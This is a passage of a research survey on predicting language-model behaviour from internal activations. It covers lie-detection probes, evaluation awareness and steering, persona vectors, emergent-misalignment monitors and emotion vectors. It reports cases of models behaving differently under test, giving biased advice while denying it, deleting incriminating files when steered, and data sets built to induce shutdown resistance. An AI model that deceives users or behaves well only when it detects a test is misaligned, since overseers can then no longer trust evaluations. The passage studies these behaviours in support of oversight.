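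Lie detection could also help predict behavior indirectly. An auditor could ask a model whether it has a certain goal and, if the probe indicates that the denial is a lie, expect the model to pursue that goal later. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors are far too unreliable to support confident claims about a model's beliefs, but this approach would have worked on the Bird Labs model. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials as lies, and the model recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions about chips. With free customers, the probe flagged 2% of its denials, and the model never recommended the company.

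The reading matched the behaviour because both came from the same context, as the compatibility principle would suggest. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would have found almost no sign of a lie and could have wrongly concluded that it gave business customers impartial advice.

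## Recognising a test and behaving differently

The Bird Labs model gave one group of customers impartial advice and another group biased advice. A model could similarly behave differently in safety tests and in ordinary use. Developers test models before release on the assumption that they will behave much the same way afterwards. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do for real users.

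Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, and it has led developers to distrust their own results. According to the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios designed to draw the model into blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had often said it was being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

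Recognising a test does no harm if the model then behaves as usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a model's capability to tell tests from real use and its propensity to consider whether a situation is a test and act on the answer. It measures only the capability because methods for measuring the propensity are still immature, but the propensity is what matters for predicting behaviour.

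### Sixteen pairs of prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means direction from last-token activations on 16 pairs of prompts written by Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

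The researchers tested this direction on 100 real chatbot conversations and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, and repeated the test with ten samples. At the best layer, the direction separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. That is a moderate result, and choosing the best layer makes it look better, since the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers of the Olmo models. The conversations and benchmark prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Matching the original pairs makes the direction less likely to track these differences, but doesn't rule this out.

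Probes can be much more accurate when the test is easier. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on prompts with an added sentence, either a warning that the answer would be scored or a statement that a friend was asking casually. The probes were 71% accurate in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 100% accurate in models with 30 and 235 billion. However, a program that searched for the added sentence would also be 100% accurate.

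Heidari and colleagues next measured how often the models said they were being tested. Each model wrote three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and another language model scored the replies from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (a change of strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The rest scored 1 (weak or ambiguous signs), except for two to six replies per model that scored higher.

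The probe's readings barely correlated with these scores. The largest correlation across all models and layers was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best from random directions.

The correlation could not have been very high, though, because the models rarely mentioned tests. If each reply counts as one data point, even a probe that ranked every reply with signs of awareness above every reply without them would reach a correlation of only about 0.39 in Qwen3-32B and 0.07 in Nemotron, which mentioned tests least. The observed 0.188 is roughly what an AUROC of 0.74 would produce. But random directions reached 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67, so much of the observed correlation may come from searching dozens of layers for the best result. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so they may not have varied much in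 how test-like they seemed. The study is good evidence that this probe predicts poorly within a benchmark, but weaker evidence that recognising a test and mentioning it are unrelated.

Steering had a clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the "evaluation" side raised the average score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often returned nothing. Some of the increase may be a side effect of disrupting the model, because the pushes could be as large as the average activation and the main steering results include no random direction for comparison.

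Representing a test, mentioning it and responding to steering therefore did not always go together. Without steering, Olmo3-32B mentioned tests more often than any other model, but it responded much less to steering than Qwen3-8B did. Steering along a direction could also make a model mention a test even when that direction hardly predicted which replies would mention one. Heidari and colleagues measured only what the steered models said about being tested, not whether they behaved more safely.

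### When test awareness appears in training

Olmo's developers released copies from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could see when these signs appeared. The base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it on example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally train it to reason before answering.

| Training stage | Olmo3-7B replies with any sign of test awareness | Olmo3-32B |
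|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After example replies | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After comparisons of replies | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

A probe could already separate tests from conversations in the base models. Training on example replies improved this separation and changed the probe's direction, which then stayed almost the same through later stages (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). The effect of steering grew during training in the 7B model, but in the 32B model it was strongest at the base stage. The 32B result conflicts with the claim in the paper's abstract that the effect grows at every stage.

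*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar late rise in how often 32B Olmo models mention tests when responding to harmful requests. These mentions were about equally common after the two middle training stages but much more common after the final one, which rewards answers that a program can check. The paper suggests that models learn to anticipate what evaluators will reward, but it does not test this explanation.

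### Recognising a test without acting on it

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 37 open-weight models on several measures of test recognition and behaviour. When asked whether a chat transcript came from a test, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance.

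Much of this ability depended on format. When the researchers put real requests into the format of benchmark questions, and test questions into casual language, Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, because it had mostly learned what benchmark questions look like. In another experiment, rewording the questions reduced the same model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, although the information was still present in its activations, where a probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

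To test whether recognition affects behaviour, Nayan and colleagues added different sentences to harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models had become more careful only because they recognised a test, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps both sentences just drew attention to the consequences of the reply.

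The researchers then correlated six measures across the models. The only significant correlation of the 15 was that models that recognised tests best were least affected by the framing of harmful requests (−0.79). It was still −0.77 after controlling for model size, so model size alone does not explain it. How well a probe could separate tests from real use had almost no correlation with how well the model itself could (−0.11). With about 35 models, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly ±0.33 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed modest links. But the results don't support the assumption that a model that is good at recognising tests will behave differently in them.

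Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) studied models that mention tests in their reasoning. Kaplan (2026) summarises their result in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writing that when a model says it is being tested, this has little effect on what it does. Feng and colleagues cite other studies in which models refused more often and scored higher on safety when they mentioned a test. The prompts could partly explain those results, because a blatantly harmful request may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse.

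### Building the link into a model

Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by creating the link themselves. According to Kaplan, they trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. Feng and colleagues add that the adjustment worked even when the prompt contained a cue that the model was being tested.

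Because the researchers had trained the model to do both things, they knew how it behaved outside tests and could check whether steering revealed that behaviour. Researchers don't have this knowledge about an ordinary model. If it behaves worse after steering, the steering may have revealed how it behaves in real use, or may simply have damaged it. Hua and colleagues' result shows that steering can reveal behaviour that a model doesn't show during tests, at least when the link between recognising a test and behaving differently was trained in deliberately. A link that forms by accident in training could be weaker, or depend on many directions.

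*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a simpler link between recognition and behaviour: it writes a marker when it takes a prompt for a test. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's rate to nearly zero on every dataset. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because someone can still test a deployed model. Changing the prompt worked better than steering the activations and takes less work, so researchers should try it first.

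Steering for test awareness can also change behaviour in models without a built-in link. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found this for compliance with harmful requests. The change is not always in the expected direction. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers and found that attacks succeeded less often when the model was steered towards "deployment" and more often when it was steered towards "evaluation". The success rate shifted by up to 7.5 percentage points on 200 harmful requests, and random directions had no such effect. In the experiment by Li, Bai and colleagues, steering two Qwen models towards "being scored" made their answers more informal.

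### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

Developers have run similar experiments on their own models, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one.

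The main test had 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
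| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the first set, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but for most directions it took misaligned actions in 5% of scenarios or fewer, and for some it took none. The 8–9% is the highest rate for any direction, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical one. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the effect, because suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. The research sabotage result is much weaker evidence, since a few per cent of 50 scenarios is only one or a few cases.

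In one scenario, company files showed that the model had been sharing confidential techniques with students. Normally, the model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed a "testing" direction, the model did its routine work and then deleted them. This suggests that test awareness can influence a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have just impaired its reasoning.

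The pattern was similar in longer simulated conversations. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model trained on user data labelled "do not use" while admitting that this broke the rules. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and none of the steered versions behaved worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a comparable experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It used three directions, for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The controls were directions from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Suppressing the test-related directions made the model mention tests less and behave somewhat worse, though still better than two earlier Claude models did without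 steering.

Mythos Preview's readiness to help people misuse it increased most. Its obedience to harmful system prompts and its deception scores rose less, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. If the model had been hiding ambitions of its own during tests, we would expect both to change more, assuming the steering removed its awareness of the test.

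### Test awareness and refusal overlap

The steering could also have increased cooperation with misuse by weakening refusal directly. Anthropic considered a similar possibility for Sonnet 4.5, that the steering directions might mix test awareness with ethical behaviour. It thought this unlikely because the prompts and feature labels did not mention good or bad conduct, but a direction can affect behaviour that its label does not mention.

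Feng and colleagues tested this possibility in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They worked with neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer that determine what it adds to the activation. They found the neurons whose values differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then held each one at its average value for the other sentences.

Holding 5,000 neurons steady almost eliminated mentions of tests, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. To check whether the loss of these mentions caused the drop in refusals, the researchers looked at cases where the model didn't mention a test with or without the intervention. In those cases, holding 30,000 neurons steady lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding 30,000 random neurons steady lowered it only to 54.5%.

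They then repeated the intervention but left unchanged whatever the layers contributed along the refusal direction. Mentions of tests stayed rare, while refusals partly recovered. Comparing the conditions gave a rough breakdown of the original fall in refusals:

| Source of the fall in refusals | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Removing mentions of a test | 4–10%, possibly zero |
| Changing what the neurons add along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
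| Other internal changes, including weaker test awareness | 39–47% |

The small first share fits Knecht and colleagues' finding that talking about a test has little effect on behaviour. The second share is harder to interpret. It might be a side effect of choosing neurons with several functions, in which case steering experiments exaggerate the influence of test awareness. But a neuron that becomes active when the model recognises a test and also pushes it towards refusal could be how recognising a test makes the model more cautious. Feng and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. Their experiment shows that test recognition and refusal are linked in one model, but not whether recognition normally triggers the refusal.

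Test awareness overlaps with other concepts too. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy raised test awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Such an experiment alone therefore doesn't show that a model which recognises tests is plotting against its developers.

### Predicting behaviour without steering

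Anthropic also checked whether test-related features predict what Sonnet 4.5 does without intervention. Anthropic used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned tests too often to leave enough cases for comparison. The model responded ten times to each of the 100 misconduct scenarios, and Anthropic measured four features, separately and added together.

Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when Anthropic measured them on the prompt alone, the only part available before the model acts. That measurement is the same for all ten responses to a scenario, so it cannot predict which of them will be misaligned. It could still predict how often the model misbehaves in each scenario, and correlating it with those rates would be a fairer evaluation.

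A model may behave badly even when its activations strongly suggest that it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases examined with a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in a fake environment that tested whether it would refuse, yet it complied. In others, the model seemed to recognise a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In a similar case, during months of simulated emotional support, the model kept directing a dependent user towards friends and a therapist while the descriptions referred to scoring and evaluation. Its written reasoning did not consider whether the conversation was a role-play or a test until much later, and then only briefly. Investigators chose transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early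 version of the model, so these cases do not show how common either pattern is.

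## Character traits before and after training

Test awareness can come and go within a conversation, but developers also want to predict more general traits, such as a tendency to flatter users, and how further training will change them. In July 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose, which are concept directions for character traits. The first ones represented evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They compared the vectors with behaviour using both activations just before a reply and changes in activations caused by training.

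### From a description to a direction

The method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) starts from a short description of a trait. For evil, one prompt tells the model to harm and manipulate people, and a contrasting prompt tells it to be harmless. The model answers the same questions under each prompt. If the question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, an evil reply might recommend keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet.

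Another language model then scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard replies that make no sense or don't show the intended behaviour, so a refusal, for instance, doesn't count as an example of evil. For each remaining reply, they average the activations at one layer over all tokens. The persona vector, v, is the mean for the evil replies minus the mean for the harmless ones.

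Sometimes no replies pass the filter, so there is nothing to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tried to build vectors for 53 traits in two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil replies, so this method gave no vector for evil. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the same model did work, so the failure did not mean that the original model had no direction for evil.

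Zeng and colleagues also found that many traits had little room to increase. Of the 53 traits, 24 were already strong without steering in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b. These included all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness. Such traits leave little variation to predict, as in LaPiere's hotel study.

### Traits during pretraining

To learn when these directions form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with the wallet.

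In OLMo, the first usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but earlier checkpoints couldn't write replies coherent enough to build a vector from. Emergence varied by trait, and humour had barely emerged by the end. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors were present in the earliest saved checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through. The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model towards the trait.

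Here too, how strongly a vector steers is a poor guide to how readily the model shows the trait. Some copies rarely showed a trait even when prompted to, yet their vectors steered as strongly as those from later copies.

The researchers also looked at which forms of evil and sycophancy appeared in the replies. Some forms, such as harming people for the sake of an ideal, were rare at every stage, and the researchers conclude that their frequency does not depend on how the vector's direction changes. That conclusion applies only to the broad mix of forms. Sadism became more common early in pretraining, when the direction was changing fastest, and the researchers connect the two. With one training run per model, it is hard to tell whether the two changes are related or just both happen early.

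### Reading a trait before the reply

In their first predictive test, Chen and colleagues project the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the persona vector and use the result to predict the trait score of the reply. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses both this projection and an average over the reply. Only the last-token projection can give a warning, because it is available before the model has written anything.

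A high correlation in this test can be misleading if some of the prompts ask for the trait and others discourage it. Here is an invented example with eight prompts:

| Instruction in the prompt | Readings | Evil scores of the replies | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be kind | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8, 14, 6, 12 | 0.14 |
| Be cruel | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 78, 84, 76, 82 | 0.14 |

The correlation across all eight prompts is 0.94. Nearly all of it comes from the difference between the groups, because the cruel instruction raises both the reading and the score. Among prompts with the same instruction, the reading is a poor predictor of which reply will be worse. A text baseline based only on which instruction was present would outperform the activations, with a correlation above 0.99.

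If a company worries that customers might slip in instructions that change the model's character, a reading that separates the groups is useful, although reading the prompt may work as well. If every conversation starts from the same instructions and the company wants to predict which conversations will go wrong, only the correlation within groups is relevant. A published correlation for this test should therefore include separate figures for each type of prompt.

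### Changes caused by fine-tuning

The second test concerns fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Researchers run the same prompts through the model before and after, and calculate

shift = v · (mean activation after − mean activation before)

Chen and colleagues measure how far fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along a trait's vector, and compare this shift with the change in how strongly the model shows the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), this work showed that the vectors predict the personality changes that fine-tuning produces.

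Much of the interest comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested an evil vector of Chen and colleagues' kind as an alarm for this. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a copy every ten steps. A copy counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to general questions were misaligned. The researchers calibrated several monitors on four data sets and tested them on 468 copies from three others:

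| What the monitor used | AUROC | Dangerous copies missed | Safe copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the evil vector | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift in any direction | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Shift along seven trait directions | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The evil vector flagged nearly all the dangerous copies, but also a quarter of the safe ones. It ranked the copies no better than the overall size of the shift did, which measures only how much the model changed. The seven directions, which included honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, did much better.

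Nghiem and colleagues then ran a test without mixed groups, training copies of four models on either dangerous sports advice or safe answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, safe training moved the trait readings at least 65% as far as dangerous training did. Even so, the seven-trait monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe copies and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones, so it was not just measuring the amount of change.

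The alarm gave little advance warning, however. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same saved copy of the model in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The monitor transferred unevenly to models with 14 billion parameters. It worked well on Phi-4, but the best-performing version missed every dangerous copy of Qwen 2.5 14B. Recalibrating it on that model's data cut the miss rate to 16.4%.

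Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. After training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. On the answers used to build the persona direction, activations moved towards it under LoRA and away from it under full fine-tuning, which matched the difference in behaviour. On a separate set of answers, they moved away under both methods, though less under LoRA. This second measurement still ranked the two models correctly, but someone relying on its sign would have wrongly concluded that LoRA made the model safer.

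Whether a reading matches behaviour can also depend on how the model is run. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. When 75% was harmful, the power-seeking reading moved 71% of the way to its level under entirely harmful training. With reasoning switched off, the model gave acceptable answers to questions about its own power and resources 30 percentage points less often than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning on, the difference was about one point, well within the noise, so the reading matched the model's behaviour only when reasoning was off.

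Kaplan also found that training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. A rise in the reading is therefore hard to interpret without a matched model trained on harmless data.

### A forecast from the first training step

Differences between groups of data sets can also make forecasts of fine-tuning's effects look more accurate than they are. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that training on examples of a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. If a study mixes data sets like these with ordinary ones, an activation reading that only distinguishes the two kinds will correlate strongly with trait expression after training.

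*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) calculates how the first step of training would change a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones, measured by their probabilities. Across 75 groups of prompts, the calculated change correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that training went on to produce. But the calculation used gradients, which show how a small change in the weights would affect the answers, rather than a persona vector, so this high correlation doesn't measure how well a persona vector would predict the change.

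But the readings for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material had a correlation of 0.99. The forecast mostly identified prompts on which the model's preference was easy to move, whatever the training data. It was much less useful for predicting which data set would do more harm. The reading was slightly higher on average for the insecure code, but 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers the models wrote themselves were misaligned after training on it, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version.

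There is better evidence that persona directions affect the outcome of training, though the effect varies. When Nadaf removed a small set of them from the activations throughout training on harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also did not learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from a persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. Perhaps training compensated for the steering, leaving a larger shift once the steering stopped.

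### Predicting behaviour from behaviour

Once a model has been fine-tuned, its behaviour on the training topic may be enough to predict its behaviour elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared rates of unsafe or sycophantic answers on two topics at a time. They converted each rate to its position on a bell curve, called a probit, and found a nearly straight line:

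probit(rate on the new topic) = α + β × probit(rate on the training topic)

Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time has a probit of 1, so its predicted probit for home repairs is −0.5, which corresponds to an unsafe rate of 31%.

A line fitted to five models together accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs of topics. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. Training only the last few layers made unsafe behaviour spread less and also changed the line. The line is still a strong baseline that doesn't require access to activations, and a persona vector should have to improve on it.

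### Forecasting from the training data

Persona vectors may be more valuable before fine-tuning, when there is no new behaviour to observe. Chen and colleagues' *projection difference* scores each training example by comparing its reply with the one the model would have written itself:

score = v · (activation for the training reply − activation for the model's own reply)

If the training reply projects onto the evil vector at 3.0 and the model's own reply at 0.5, the score is the difference, 2.5, and training on the example should make the model more evil. A training reply much like the model's own gets a score close to zero and teaches the model little. Averaging the scores gives a forecast for the whole data set.

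*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores by removing examples and retraining, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and data sets that were half harmful and half harmless. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally reduced the trait, while training on only those examples increased it. The scores worked best when the training data resembled the questions used to measure the trait, as with bad medical advice and evil. On maths problems with mistakes, they were less reliable than slower methods that estimate how each example would change the weights. A simpler score, which leaves out the model's own reply, sometimes failed completely on these problems.

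The simpler score did well on OASST1, a set of real conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of OASST1 raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that were lowest on the simpler score gave an evil score of 0.8, with the same result as the full set on a test of conversational ability. All of these evil scores are very low, so this is weak evidence about data that would do serious harm.

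Reading the training data is another way to forecast a model's behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built 6,575 data sets that look fairly ordinary but cause behaviour such as resisting shutdown in models trained on them. In trials on a sample of 64 data sets, machine learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour the data would cause 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues mention screening with persona vectors as another method to test on the collection. It would need to score above 86% to improve on the language model's reading of the text.

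## Emotion concepts, blackmail and cheating

Traits such as sycophancy are supposed to be stable, but some bad behaviour seems to depend on the situation. For example, a model that writes honest code for an easy task may cheat after its tenth failed attempt at a hard one. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that directions for emotions such as desperation influence this kind of behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They use the term "functional emotions" and stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything.

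### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experiences that emotion, or 205,200 stories in all. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The *emotion vector* for desperation is then

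v = mean activation for the desperate stories − mean activation across all emotions

The subtraction removes what all the stories share, such as being short fiction. Other features unrelated to emotion could still affect the readings, so the researchers also ran emotionally neutral conversations through the model. They found the directions along which the activations from these conversations varied most, took enough of them to account for half the variation, and removed them from each vector, as ablation removes a direction from an activation. This made the readings less noisy from token to token but did not change the main findings.

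The prompt for the stories banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, but other words can still reveal the emotion, such as "funeral" in a story about grief. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the procedure with word vectors instead of activations, using 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. The word vectors identified the right emotion with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, so success on stories is weak evidence that a model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

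In a better test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says they have taken some Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" reading increases and the "calm" reading decreases. An average of word vectors would probably miss this, because the danger comes from the combination of the number and the drug.

### Emotion vectors in other models

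The 171 vectors have a layout much like the one psychologists find in people's ratings of emotions. The main direction along which they differ runs from unpleasant to pleasant (*valence*), and the next runs roughly from calm to intense (*arousal*). Two replications tested whether open-weight models share this layout. In June 2026, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two small chat models. In September, Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, studied a larger model that had been through pretraining only. The table gives the correlations with human ratings:

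| Model | Study | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sofroniew and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Apertus-8B | van der Ben and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.17 or 0.45, depending on the stories |
| Gemma-4-E4B | van der Ben and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.21 or 0.41, depending on the stories |
| Gemma 2 27B (base model) | Hollowell | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Valence replicated well, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because it appeared as a separate axis only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers. Neither study tested whether the vectors affect or predict what a model does. An orderly arrangement of the vectors is little evidence that they do, since Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 even in Gemma's fixed word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text.

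Hollowell also found that, across 47,274 ordinary documents, 52.6% of the vectors activated most strongly on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The vectors did tend to respond to emotional passages as a whole, so an alarm based on an average over many tokens is safer than one based on a spike at a single token.

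In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) tested a very narrow behaviour, namely whether two small Qwen models label a text as positive or negative. On tweets, removing eight emotion directions reduced the models' accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions of matched strength. On film reviews, the extra losses were smaller and not significant. When Khan and colleagues used the emotion readings to correct the models' answers to 20,000 product reviews, accuracy improved, but not consistently more than when they used only the models' own output probabilities, so the readings added little predictive value beyond those probabilities.

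### Stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues first looked for a link between emotion concepts and Claude's preferences. They listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between two at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

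They then asked the model separately how it would feel about each activity, and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Next, they steered the model with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, on the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead would win about 77% of comparisons.

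Emotions whose readings correlated more strongly with preference also had larger steering effects in the same direction (r = 0.85 across the 35 emotions). Reading and steering agreed more closely here than they did for the truthfulness and deception probes. But the researchers chose the 35 emotions to cover the range from strongly negative to strongly positive correlations, which makes a high r easier to get. The steering may also have changed how the model interpreted the activities. For example, steering toward hostility on the description of a dull spreadsheet task may make the model read it as a different kind of task.

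The experiment measured stated preferences. The model wrote "A" or "B" and never carried out or declined an activity, so the experiment resembles LaPiere's letter more than his visits to hotels. The activities ranged from kindness to fraud, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between harmful and harmless activities, which a text baseline could detect from the descriptions alone.

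The correlations also changed with the wording of the question when Anthropic repeated the comparison on Claude Mythos Preview. With the default wording, the reading most strongly associated with preference was "awestruck", with a correlation of 0.50. When the question was about being most helpful, it was "desperate", at 0.48. One of the model's favourite tasks was to help a desperate small business owner who had missed a loan deadline while in hospital. The reading may well describe the owner, so the correlation probably doesn't mean that the model seeks out desperation.

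*Fable and Mythos model welfare* reports that emotion probes on the later Claude Mythos 5 indicated more joy and less fear when the prompt introduced the questioner as Anthropic's model welfare team.

### Whose emotion a reading describes

Emotion vectors track the emotion relevant at each token, so they track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story and may return to tracking the Assistant's when the story ends.

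To separate the user's emotions from the Assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts to which a sensible reply would differ in emotional tone from the user's message. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency and asks what the model thinks. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. When the model then wrote 20 tokens of its reply, the average readings over those tokens correlated at 0.87 with readings at the colon and at 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message.

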